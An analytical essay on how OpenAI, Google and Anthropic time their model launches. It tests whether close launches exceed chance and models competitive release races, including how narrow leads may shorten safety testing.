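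Two days earlier, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had linked the code red more closely to new releases. According to Fortune (2025), he told a conference that a big part of the code red was speeding up model improvements, and that people would see an exciting series of releases "starting fairly soon".

OpenAI had good reasons to play down any hurry. It faced lawsuits accusing it of rushing models to market, including one filed on the day of the launch, and admitting that Google's success had set its schedule would have been awkward. Still, there are independent reasons to believe some of what the executives said.

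#### Why both accounts can be true

GPT-5.2 launched 23 days after Gemini 3 and ten days after the memo, which was too little time to develop a frontier model. Aidan Clark, who led research on training at OpenAI, told reporters that the improvements in GPT-5.2 included pretraining, the long first stage of building a model.

OpenAI also said that outside customers, including Notion, Box and Shopify, had been testing GPT-5.2 for "several weeks". Kahn concluded that OpenAI must have completed the model before the code red. If "several" means at least three, the customers had it by about 20 November, within days of Gemini 3's launch. They may have had an early version that OpenAI kept refining, as it did with o1 even after launch, but OpenAI had already done most of the work.

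Moving a launch date is much easier. If OpenAI had originally planned to launch later in December, it moved the date forward by at most 20 days, and probably by less than two weeks, because companies avoid launching between Christmas and New Year. A lab whose customers are already testing a model could save that much time by ending refinement sooner or by dropping the extra time it had set aside for problems.

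A lab can spend many months on a model and still move its launch forward by two weeks. Simo said the model had taken months of work, but The Verge had not claimed otherwise. She may well be right that the code red did not affect the date, since Altman had already promised the model for the next week when he declared it. But Gemini 3 could have led him to make that promise as well as declare the code red.

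The executives' broader claim, that GPT-5.2 was not a response to Gemini 3, is harder to reconcile with The Verge's report. OpenAI did not develop the model in response to Gemini 3, but whether it chose the launch date in response depends on its plans before 18 November, which the executives' reasons don't cover. A lab with several models in development can in fact respond to a rival more easily, because it is more likely to have one that is nearly ready.

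OpenAI probably launched GPT-5.2 days or a couple of weeks earlier than planned. The evidence is about as good as it is for GPT-4o. Kahn and colleagues had more sources on GPT-4o, but only The Verge's sources on GPT-5.2 described a previous schedule. A release calendar from early November would settle the question.

#### What the code red delayed

Competition with Google also delayed some of OpenAI's products. Altman postponed advertising, which the company needed for revenue, and moved people from agents and Sora to ChatGPT. OpenAI's "adult mode" also slipped from December to early 2026, but Simo said the company was still working on telling teenagers from adults.

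According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had used code reds before to make staff drop less important work and concentrate on a single goal. Altman expected one or two a year, each lasting six to eight weeks, according to a Particle News summary of the same week's interviews. He also said that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI less than he had feared. If code reds are that routine, we can infer little from the name alone about how alarmed the company was.

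Altman made those remarks a week after GPT-5.2 came out, when it suited him to sound calm. In August 2026 he was more candid, telling TIME that OpenAI had made missteps and that "specifically on pretraining in research, we fell behind where we wanted to be", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). Google's researchers had said that better pretraining was one reason Gemini 3 was strong. Altman's admission was inconvenient for a company still trying to catch up, which makes it more likely that the worry in December 2025 was real. By August 2026 OpenAI was also winding down Sora, which the memo had only paused.

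### Google's "code red" of 2022

Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, in December 2022, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, because executives feared that chatbots could threaten its search business. Google took 68 days from ChatGPT's launch to announce Bard and 111 days to open it to the public, while OpenAI took 23 days to respond to Gemini 3.

The difference comes mostly from what each company had ready. Google had strong language models in 2022, but Pichai did not think it had a chatbot fit to release. "It still had a lot of issues at that time," he said in a 2025 interview that Goldman quoted. Google therefore had to finish a product, and the mistake in Bard's advertisement suggests the company hurried. In December 2025, OpenAI only had to put a new model into a product that millions of people already used every day.

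Pichai also said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line". The remark shows that Google had a chatbot in mind before ChatGPT. It doesn't establish whether ChatGPT made Google launch earlier, or by how much, because he may have been counting from ChatGPT's launch, and Bard opened roughly a few months after that.

### 2026

The crowding continued after GPT-5.2. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, less than half an hour later. Both labs are in San Francisco and usually launch in the morning, so launches on the same day will often be close together. The short gap, which drew a lot of comment, therefore adds little to the fact that they chose the same day.

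OpenAI could have been ready to launch and waited for Anthropic to go first, or each company could have chosen that Thursday without knowing the other's plans. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.2 eight weeks earlier, and Anthropic had launched Opus 4.5 a little over ten weeks earlier. At the pace of the previous autumn, both were due for another launch.

Government vetting could also affect a launch date, because a lab that has to wait for officials cannot easily launch on the morning of a competitor's event. In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages so that the government could vet it (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO*).

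Share listings then gave the labs another kind of date to plan around. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026, two days before investors expected Anthropic's shares to begin trading. Wright (2026) argued in *Anthropic Could Be the Real Winner in OpenAI’s Latest Model Release* that the listing made it especially important for OpenAI to impress people, but the early reviews were poor. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *华人研究员接连离职、GPT-6.2口碑失守* that in the same week Google launched Gemini 4 Neon, and Anthropic completed its listing and announced a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI had enough notice and a motive to time its launch around Anthropic's listing, as it had with Google I/O in 2024, but this time no insider has publicly said that it did. Anthropic had reason to want good news that week whatever its rivals were doing.

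## Could so many close launches be a coincidence?

For most close launches, the dates are the only evidence that one lab was reacting to another. The strength of that evidence depends on how many close launches would have happened if the labs had ignored one another.

### An illustration

Suppose that three labs each launch ten models a year, on days picked at random from 250 working days. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Each of one lab's ten launches could share a day with any of another lab's ten, which makes 100 possible pairs of launches. Three labs can be matched up in three ways, so there are 300 possible pairs.

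Any one pair of launches has a 1 in 250 chance of falling on the same day, so 300 pairs would produce an average of 300 ÷ 250 = 1.2 same-day pairs a year. The chance of a year with none is about e^−1.2, or 30 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 70 per cent. If commentators also count launches one working day apart, a rival could match each launch on any of three days instead of one. The average then rises to 3.6 pairs a year, and the chance of a year with none falls to about 3 per cent.

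The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of launches. If each lab launched 20 models instead of ten, there would be 1,200 pairs and an average of 4.8 same-day matches. Six labs with ten launches each would produce an average of six same-day matches.

### Why GPT-4o's date is stronger evidence

A match with a date fixed in advance is much less likely than a match between any two dates. The chance that one of a lab's ten launches falls on the working day before a particular conference is about 10 in 250, or 4 per cent. Similarly, in a lecture hall of 85 people, two people almost certainly share a birthday, but *Lecture 5*, a set of course notes on coincidences, gives the chance that someone else has your birthday as only 21 per cent.

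OpenAI released GPT-4o on the working day before Google I/O 2024, whose date was already public. If OpenAI was aiming for that day, it would very probably have hit it, so the match is up to 25 times as likely if the timing was deliberate as it is if OpenAI ignored the conference. A shared launch day among the three labs is at most 1.4 times as likely if deliberate, because it would happen by chance in 70 per cent of years.

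The 4 per cent is not the probability that OpenAI chose its date innocently, which also depends on how likely OpenAI was to try to time a launch against a rival and on what insiders said about it.

The figure is also too low if people would have been just as struck by a match with some other conference. With six conferences a year, the chance that a lab launches a model the day before at least one of them is about 21 per cent. This rises to 38 per cent if a launch by either of two labs counts, and to 76 per cent if launches on the day of the conference or the day after also count. I/O is the main annual showcase of one of OpenAI's largest rivals, so there are probably only two or three comparable events. In that case, the chance of a match would be around 10 per cent, which is still fairly low.

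Before I/O 2025, BGR asked whether OpenAI would upstage the conference again. This was a fairer test because BGR named the conference in advance. OpenAI launched no new model on the eve of I/O that year.

### How often the labs launched models

Epoch AI publishes a dated list of models with their scores on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table below counts the launches by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on that list, with everything a lab released on one day counted as a single launch. The list includes small models and updates, so the table also shows how many launches set a new record on the index. The last two columns show how many pairs of launches by different labs would be expected to fall on the same day if the labs picked working days at random, and how many did.

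| Year | Launches | Launches that set a record | Same-day pairs expected | Same-day pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 18 | 6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2025 | 28 | 7 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2026, to 13 August | 19 | 4 | 0.8 | 1 |

The number of launches rose 3.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, while the expected number of same-day pairs rose 12-fold. Close launches would therefore have become much more common even if no lab had changed how it picked its dates. The two same-day pairs found were on 5 August 2025 and 5 February 2026.

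The list leaves out the first version of Claude, which Anthropic announced the day OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023. Adding it would create a same-day pair in a year when the probability of one occurring by chance was only about 10 per cent. Launches were rarer then, so that match is harder to attribute to chance than the later ones.

Other counts also show a rise, but their totals depend heavily on what they include. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 24 flagship models from seven labs in 2025, while *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (Keenable, 2026) put the figure at 84 from ten labs. Segreto noted that much of the industry-wide rise came from more companies entering the field, though OpenAI and Anthropic had each roughly halved their average gap between launches in 2025.

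### Why launches bunch together anyway

Labs favor midweek launches rather than picking days at random. Of the 54 launches on Epoch's list from 2023 to 2025, 45 fell on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. Eight fell on a Monday and one, o3-mini, on a Friday.

Such habits make same-day launches more likely. The probabilist David Aldous explains in *Lecture 6* that when some days are more popular than others, you can find the chance that two people share a day by adding up the squares of each day's probability. For the labs' weekdays, this gives about a 26 per cent chance that two launches in the same week would share a day, compared with 20 per cent if all five days were equally popular. In the illustration, the average number of same-day pairs would rise from 1.2 to 1.6 a year.

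The habit became much stronger in 2026, when 18 of the 19 launches up to mid-August fell on a Tuesday or a Thursday. At that rate, two labs launching in the same week would share a day nearly half the time. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched on Thursday 5 February. GPT-4o, by contrast, came out on a Monday, an unusual day for a launch. If a lab launches on Mondays as rarely as these three labs did, its chance of launching on one particular Monday falls from 4 per cent to about 3 per cent.

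Holidays leave fewer days for launches, so more launches will fall close together by chance. Agmon's *A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony* (2012) illustrates this effect with an example from neuroscience. Two nerve cells each fire 10,000 times in 250 seconds, and by chance they should fire almost simultaneously about 400 times. But if an outside signal silences both cells for a fifth of that time, all their firing happens in the remaining 200 seconds, and the expected number rises to 500. A researcher who didn't know about the silence would wrongly conclude that the cells were linked.

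Epoch's list has no launch by the three labs between 18 December and 20 January in any of the last three winters, although Google released an experimental model on 19 December 2024. That break takes up only about a twelfth of the working year, so accounting for it would raise the illustration's average from 1.2 pairs to about 1.3, a smaller effect than that of weekdays.

Conferences have a stronger effect because they concentrate launches in particular weeks. Once Google and Anthropic had set the dates of their May 2025 events, their launches could fall close together without either company reacting to the other.

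Labs may also finish models at similar times because they buy the same new chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, larger clusters, longer training and better hardware have driven the growth in computing power used for training. If several labs receive new Nvidia chips in the same season, they may complete bigger models a few months later. The effect can only be loose, since labs build data centres at different speeds and Google trains mainly on its own chips.

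New methods spread in a similar way. Within six months of OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had all released reasoning models. They were broadly following OpenAI, but could have done so without paying attention to one another's launch dates.

Chips and methods can explain why launches cluster within the same month or two, but not why two labs launch on the same morning. Labs' habit of launching on certain weekdays can explain some of the shared mornings. A test of whether labs react to one another has to account for all of these factors.

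### The matches people remember

For 48 of the 54 launches from 2023 to 2025, neither of the other two labs launched a model on the same day or the working day before or after. For example, Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, four weeks after Google's previous launch on the list and four weeks before OpenAI's next one. People rarely write articles about two labs launching models a month apart, so these cases are easy to forget.

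People also tend to decide what counts as a match after seeing it. A preview, an acquisition or a teaser video can stand in for a launch, and "close" can mean the same hour or the same week. Such loose criteria make chance matches more likely. With enough opportunities, even very unlikely events become probable, a principle that the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller called the "law of truly large numbers", according to Nautilus' *Coincidences in my life have me wondering*. *A Double Birthday Paradox in the Study of Coincidences* (2024) warns that coincidences can confuse scientific analysis because people usually discover them after the fact.

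*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) claims that labs now release models in "synchronized bursts" around the Lunar New Year because each expects its competitors to do the same. Its examples include three American models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out within six weeks alongside several Chinese ones. But at their 2025 pace, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would together make about three launches in any six weeks, so these three could be a coincidence. The claim may still be right about Chinese labs, which have better reasons to plan around the holiday.

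### How to test it properly

A proper test would start with a list of launches not chosen for their closeness in time. Two economics papers contain such lists, compiled to study how financial markets react to new models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) covers 47 models, and *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 frontier releases and 36 others. Neither list is ready to use. For example, when a lab's website gives an announcement date, the first list uses that instead of the launch date.

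Before looking for matches, the tester would also have to define a launch by choosing one country and one form of access, because release dates can differ by both. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that labs delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the European Union, compared with the United States. Claude 3 Opus reached developers in the EU at once, but the web version arrived 71 days late.

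Careless dating can even make separate launches appear to coincide. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 to 9 April 2025, but xAI launched Grok 3 in February and Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March. Epoch's newer list moves Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March, which is still several days late.

The next step is to count the close pairs and compare the total with those from thousands of shuffled calendars. For each calendar, a computer would randomly move every launch, except those at a lab's own conference, a week or two earlier or later, keeping it on the same weekday and out of the holidays. This would preserve the busy months and popular weekdays but break any link between one lab's exact date and another's. If the real calendar had more close pairs than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, chance and shared habits would be a poor explanation.

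Agmon uses the same idea for nerve cells, and his advice on how far to move events applies here too. Moving launches by several months would erase the busy seasons and make ordinary bunching look deliberate, while moving them by only a day would leave most close pairs close, whether or not they were deliberate. A second version of the test could keep each launch in its own week and draw a new weekday based on how often labs usually launch on each day. That would show whether labs that launch in the same week choose the same day unusually often, but it would miss a lab that deliberately picked the same week as a rival.

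The order of launches matters as well, because a lab that responds to a rival's model must launch second. Donges, Schleussner and colleagues (2015), in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series*, developed a way to measure this and used it to study whether floods trigger epidemics. Suppose one lab launches N models at random over T days. The chance that at least one of them falls in the w days before a given launch by another lab is:

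1 − (1 − w/T)^N

If Google launched ten models in a year of 250 working days, the formula gives an 18 per cent chance that any given OpenAI launch would follow one of them within five working days by coincidence. A researcher could compare the real share with that figure, then swap the two labs to see whether Google follows OpenAI more often than the reverse. Donges and colleagues recommend simulations instead of the formula when there are few events, as there are here.

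Nobody appears to have published such a test of AI launches. Epoch's list allows a rough version for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from 2023 to 2025. Allowing for weekdays, chance would produce about two same-day pairs, and the list has one. Chance would also produce nearly five pairs at most one working day apart, and the list has three: GPT-4o and a Gemini update in May 2024, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in April 2025, and the launches of 5 August 2025. By this count, the three labs' launches were no closer together than expected if the labs had ignored one another.

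Even a careful test would probably miss a few deliberately timed launches. If chance alone would produce two same-day pairs, it would take about six to show convincingly that there were more than chance would explain. OpenAI could have timed GPT-4o against Google I/O, and GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, without detectably changing the overall pattern.

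## Why would a narrow lead make a lab release sooner?

Overall, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic launched models no closer together than would be expected by chance. Yet insiders said that OpenAI chose the dates of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with Google in mind, and a lab has a reason to do that only if launching late hurts it. The harm depends on how far ahead the best model is and how quickly customers leave a model that has fallen behind.

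### How narrow were the leads?

On the Arena leaderboard, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, so the gap between two models' ratings indicates how often one should beat the other.

In early 2023, OpenAI's best model scored 1,322 and Google's 1,117, according to *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. Under the Elo formula used in chess, OpenAI's model would have won about three quarters of the votes between the two. In the 2025 Index, the top four labs were about 97 points apart. By March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another, and Anthropic's model would have beaten OpenAI's only about 53 per cent of the time.

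The gap between the two best models narrowed mostly early in the period. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) put it at 4.9 per cent of the score in 2023 and 0.7 per cent in 2024.

Arena scores may make labs look closer than they are. Stanford HAI cited research showing that training on extra Arena-style data can raise a model's scores there, so labs may partly be learning what voters like. Epoch AI's capabilities index avoids that problem by using benchmarks instead of votes. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year, while the next longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. The top place has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

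Many of those changes were too small to measure reliably. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, Epoch AI scored it at 153.4, about three points above OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI's main models improved by roughly one point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so OpenAI was about three months behind. GPT-5.2 then scored 153.8, putting OpenAI back ahead by less than half a point. But the margin of error for each score spans more than nine points, so either model could have been better. In June 2026 the top two were again almost level, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0.

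Labs' reputations changed more slowly than their scores. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) described OpenAI as looking unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, when Google became the lab to beat. Anthropic had taken Google's place by the following spring, after its coding tool became popular and it overtook OpenAI in revenue from businesses.

Chinese labs were further behind on Epoch AI's index than on Arena. DeepSeek-R1 was only five Arena points below the best American model in February 2025, but Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Open-weight models from any country were closer to the best models. Epoch AI first estimated that they were three months behind, and later put the gap since January 2026 at four months. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's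 *Leading AI companies*. A lab that sells access to a closed model therefore has only a few months before customers can download something about as capable.

### How quickly customers leave

OpenRouter's records show how fast models lose market share. Zhang and colleagues followed 62 frontier versions, meaning those in the top tenth for capability at launch. They started counting four weeks after launch, to give developers time to adopt each one. The median version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty. After a year it had about 4 per cent of its starting share left. GPT-4o, for example, rose to 18 per cent of the marketplace's revenue but was below 1 per cent a year after its launch.

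Newer models from rival labs took about four fifths of the share that a version lost. Zhang and colleagues estimated this from models that were at least 26 weeks old and had not changed in price. Because these models were not changing, any fall in their share had to come from better alternatives, and the economists could see which models had gained. The lab's own newer versions took 10 to 14 per cent, or about a third if customers prefer to stay with the same company. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of the loss. The estimate for rivals rests on only 28 versions and falls to about two thirds under another definition of a frontier version, but rivals remain the main cause.

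The same data give little reason to answer a rival's launch within a day. A version's share fell by about 23 per cent on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival model came out, and by about 21 per cent in the rare four-week periods without such a launch. The size of the loss was also unrelated to how good the newest rival was. Customers were leaving for a stream of better models, which arrived so often that their effects overlapped and the economists could not isolate the damage from any single launch.

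When a market is growing, a model can lose share without losing much revenue. OpenRouter grew so fast that the median frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8 per cent less than at the start. If OpenRouter had grown only as fast as the big labs' total revenue, which grew more slowly, that version would have earned 67 to 78 per cent less.

Large companies that have tested a model and built it into their systems probably switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers do. Even on OpenRouter, the speed of switching depends on the task. A frontier version lost half its share of programming in nine weeks and half its share of role-play in about seven months, while its share of translation did not fall. Anthropic sells largely to software developers, so it has more reason to worry about releasing a model late than a lab whose customers mostly want conversation.

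A model version has to earn its money soon after launch. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the median version from OpenAI or Anthropic brings in, over its whole life, about five times its early monthly revenue. To recover training costs of $100 million to $1 billion, a version would need to be earning roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion a year within a month of launch.

A lab reuses data, methods and sometimes the same base model from one version to the next. When a release put a lab clearly ahead of the other leading developers, about two thirds of that lead remained after six months and two fifths after a year. One late launch can ruin a version's sales and still leave the lab among the leaders.

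### What a small gap does to sales

Zhang and colleagues built a formula that connects a lab's share of customers to the capability of its best model. With equal prices and features, it is:

share of lab i = e^(2.74 × kᵢ) ÷ (A + the sum of e^(2.74 × k) over all the labs)

Here k is a model's capability, measured in standard deviations across the models on sale. A is the appeal of everything else, such as free and little-known models. The best available model improves by about 1.03 standard deviations a year, so a gap of 0.3 is about three and a half months of progress.

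Suppose three equally good labs each have a 27 per cent share, and everything else has the remaining 19 per cent. The odds that a customer picks a particular lab are 27 to 73, or 0.37. If that lab moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead, its odds are multiplied by e^(2.74 × 0.3), or about 2.3, and rise to 0.84. Its share rises to 46 per cent, and each of the other two labs drops to 20 per cent. If the lab instead falls 0.3 standard deviations behind two rivals that are level, its odds are divided by 2.3 and its share drops to 14 per cent.

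In November 2025, Gemini 3 led OpenAI by roughly this much on Epoch's index. If the formula is approximately right, OpenAI could have expected to lose about a quarter of its freely switching customers if it didn't release a better model.

The table below uses the same formula to illustrate what a lab loses by releasing late, but it is not a result from the paper. It assumes that one lab is late while both rivals keep up with the frontier, that customers have had time to react, and that the late lab does not use the extra time to improve its model.

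| How far behind the lab is | Gap in standard deviations | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| Not behind | 0 | 27.0% |
| One day | 0.003 | 26.8% |
| One week | 0.02 | 25.9% |
| Four weeks | 0.08 | 22.9% |
| Twelve weeks | 0.24 | 16.2% |

A lab that stays four weeks behind loses about 15 per cent of its sales. It would lose less from a single four-week delay, because customers take about five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual adjustment. The lab's share at the end of the four weeks would be closer to 26 per cent than 23.

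A one-day delay costs the lab less than 1 per cent of its sales. Lost customers can therefore explain why a lab might want to release a model in May instead of June, but not why it would choose the day before Google I/O. To choose that day, the lab must care about something the formula leaves out, such as headlines or investors' opinions. Insiders also gave attention as the motive for GPT-4o's release date.

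In one demanding test, Zhang and colleagues used the formula to predict how fast frontier versions would lose share in twelve kinds of work. On average, the predictions were within a few per cent of the real rates, but for translation the formula predicted a steady fall that did not happen. The figure of 2.74 is less certain than the formula, because it comes from comparing models that differ in many ways and was lower after May 2025, when most traffic went to a few models of similar quality.

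### When is an improvement worth releasing?

A lab's researchers improve its models continuously, but customers get the improvements only when the lab releases a new version. Each release has a fixed cost, which Zhang and colleagues describe as evaluation, safety work and the setup needed to serve the model. Their rule is that a lab should wait until its unreleased improvement reaches a threshold, at which:

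g × G′(Δ) = r × (G(Δ) − r × F)

Δ is the size of the unreleased improvement and g is how fast it grows. G(Δ) is the extra profit per year from releasing it, and G′(Δ) is how much that profit rises with a little more improvement. F is the fixed cost of a release, and r is the rate at which the lab discounts future profits. The left side is what the lab gains by waiting slightly longer for a better model, and the right side is what it loses by delaying the profit it could already have. The lab should wait as long as the left side is larger.

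The threshold rises with the fixed cost, so if evaluation and safety work become more expensive, the lab releases fewer versions, each a bigger improvement on the last. But in this model the lab always does the safety work, and the work costs money but takes no time, so the rule cannot describe a lab that skips a test to meet a release date.

It also assumes that rivals do nothing. To see how a close rival affects the timing, we have to assume the lab expects that rival to choose its release dates too.

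### A race between two labs

Preemption means acting earlier than would otherwise be best in order to move before a rival. Suppose two labs would each do best to release in June if they had no rival, but the first to release wins more customers. One lab then has a reason to release in May, which gives the other a reason to release in April. They stop moving earlier when the benefit of going first no longer outweighs the harm of releasing too soon.

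Zhang and colleagues simulated a version of this race in which two equal labs decide each month whether to release their latest model or wait. A lab that releases pays the fixed cost and catches up completely with the frontier; otherwise, it falls another month behind. Customers split between the labs according to the formula above, and each lab bases its decision only on the ages of the two current models.

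The table gives the cost of a release as a percentage of the whole market's annual revenue, so 0.4 per cent would be $80 million in a market worth $20 billion a year. The last two columns show how often each lab would release if the two labs maximised their joint profit, and how often each would release if a planner chose for the combined benefit of labs and customers.

| Cost of a release | Releases per lab per year | Months after the rival's release | Changes of lead per year | Releases if the labs colluded | Releases a planner would choose |
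|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.8% | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| 1–3% | No stable pattern | – | – | 1.5–2 | 6 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 4 |

Competition makes the labs release sooner at every release cost where the race settles into a pattern. At a cost of 0.4 per cent, each lab releases every two months, whereas two colluding labs would each release every three. The effect is much smaller when releases are expensive. At costs between 1 and 3 per cent, the race doesn't settle, because each lab keeps changing its plan in response to the other's.

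In this race, the two labs take turns and never release in the same month, because both would then pay for a release and neither would get ahead. The race therefore explains frequent launches better than same-day launches, such as those of 5 August 2025.

#### The race compared with the data

The leading labs released four to six versions a year, which matches the rows where a release costs less than 1 per cent. In those rows, a lab releases one or two months after its rival, but the real gap was shorter. Anthropic, which earned the most on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, released its frontier models a median of one week after a rival's release.

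Part of the difference is that Anthropic had more than one rival. Zhang and colleagues counted 30 frontier versions over the period, 22 of them from other labs, or about one every five weeks. If Anthropic had picked its dates at random, its median release would have come between three and four weeks after the latest rival's. The actual median of one week is shorter, but Anthropic had only eight such releases, so luck could account for the difference. Busy seasons would also shorten the gap, even if no lab was reacting to another.

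### If a faulty release does harm

The planner in the simulation would release models more often than competing labs do, which suggests that the race is too slow. When a lab improves its model, some of its added profit is only taken from rivals, and customers get some value that they do not pay for. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the profit taken from rivals is only about three quarters as large as this unpaid value, so a lab captures too little of the benefit and improves its models too slowly.

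But the simulation includes no harm from faulty models. Safety work is part of the cost of a release, but a lab in the simulation could do that work badly without causing any damage.

The table gives a rough idea of how much harm would reverse the conclusion. When each release costs 0.6 per cent of the market's annual revenue, competing labs release four times a year and the planner would prefer twelve. But the planner would choose four if each release cost 4 per cent. So if an average release did harm worth another 3.4 per cent of revenue, the labs' pace would be about right, and with much more harm it would be too fast. In a market of $20 billion a year, that is $680 million per release, equivalent to a one in a thousand chance of a $680 billion disaster. This illustration treats every release as equally risky, and nobody knows the true figure for current models.

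Other models of the race focus on harm. According to Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argued in *Racing to the Precipice* that intense competition would push companies or countries to lower their safety standards to move faster.

A narrow lead increases the pressure to release sooner because safety testing takes time. A lab that is three months ahead can spend four weeks on tests and still release first. If it is only one week ahead, the same tests put it in second place, unless its rival tests for just as long. OpenAI reportedly fitted its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week.

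Tan goes further and argues that even a large risk to the lab itself may not slow the race. He considers two players, companies or countries, competing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). He assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that a disaster would hurt both players equally, whichever caused it.

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and deployment costs 10. There is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost each player 1,000, and in that case nobody gets the prize. On average:

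- The player that deploys first gets 80 from the prize, pays 10 and loses 200 to the risk of disaster, for a total of −130.
- The player that comes second gets no prize and still loses 200.

Both players would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then get 0. But a player that expects its rival to deploy does better by going first (−130) than by holding back (−200). The size of the disaster doesn't change this choice, because it lowers both totals equally. If the disaster were ten times as bad, both would fall by 1,800, and going first would still be better by 70. Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of cases in which players rationally deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse.

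He proposes two solutions. The law could make going first more costly by holding a player that deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm to everyone. Alternatively, the players could agree in advance to share the prize, so that second place is more attractive.

The model launches of 2023 to 2025 fit this description only partly. Second place was worth a great deal, since in the demand formula a lab 0.3 standard deviations behind two rivals still keeps 14 per cent of the market. Much of the damage from a faulty launch also fell on the company responsible. When Bard made a mistake in its advertisement, Alphabet's shares fell and OpenAI lost nothing. A loss like that does not cancel out, so it should make a lab more careful. Tan's argument applies best to harm a lab would share with everyone else, such as a pandemic started with a model's help.

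### Reasons to wait

A narrow lead can also favour waiting, because it limits what a lab can gain by going first. In the demand formula, a lab one week ahead of two equal rivals has 28 per cent of customers instead of 27. If releasing a week early risks an embarrassing failure, waiting may be better for business, even without counting harm to anyone else.

A lab may also do better to save up improvements for one large release. If it has 27 per cent of the market, an improvement of 0.1 standard deviations raises its share to 33 per cent, a second equal improvement raises it to 39, and a third to 46, so each step is worth more than the one before. A lab that has to pay for every release would often prefer one jump of 0.3 to three small steps. The gains stop growing once the lab has about half the market.

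The frontier moves by about 0.08 standard deviations in four weeks. If a lab can use a four-week delay to improve its model by more than that, it will launch in a stronger position than if it had released early, though it gives up some sales in the meantime.

Uncertainty is another reason to delay a release. Economists have long argued that a company should put off an investment it cannot undo if it may soon learn whether the investment will fail. A rival normally weakens that argument, but Tan cites work by Helen Weeds showing that with enough uncertainty both competitors may hold back. Weeds compares them to marathon runners who keep pace with each other and put off the sprint. A lab that doubts whether its safeguards work has a similar reason to wait, provided more testing would settle the question.

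Waiting can make sense even when everyone shares the harm, if the rival is more careful. In the example above, the disaster didn't affect the choice because both players faced a 20 per cent risk whoever deployed. If the rival's system carried a risk of only 10 per cent, a player that let the rival go first would lose 100 on average instead of 200, which is better than the −130 from deploying first.

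Finally, a lab may wait if it believes its rivals will wait too. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that two players can both stick to safe development when the expected harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that they describe the choice before a race begins, while his players are already racing and each assumes the other will not stop. The two accounts therefore differ on what each lab can reasonably expect of the other. A lab with a narrow lead has little time to recover if it wrongly expects its rival to wait.

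An agreement among the leading labs would not remove all the pressure to release sooner either. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if every closed-model lab stopped improving its models while open-weight models kept advancing at the frontier's usual pace, each would lose about 40 per cent of its share in a year.

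## Did the competition over dates shorten safety testing?

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before launching it in March 2023. Two years later, some o3 testers had only days. Over the same period, labs' leads over one another narrowed, so they had more to lose by waiting for test results. Competition probably shortened testing for GPT-4o, because OpenAI seems to have chosen the launch date with Google in mind and then refused to move it for the safety staff. The evidence for other models is much weaker, and testing can become shorter for reasons unrelated to rivals.

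### GPT-4o's week of tests

Most of the public evidence about GPT-4o's testing comes from a Washington Post investigation published in July 2024. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to rush tests for catastrophic risks because the company's leaders had set a May launch date. OpenAI defined catastrophic risks as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply its new rules for such risks, and testers fitted the work into a single week.

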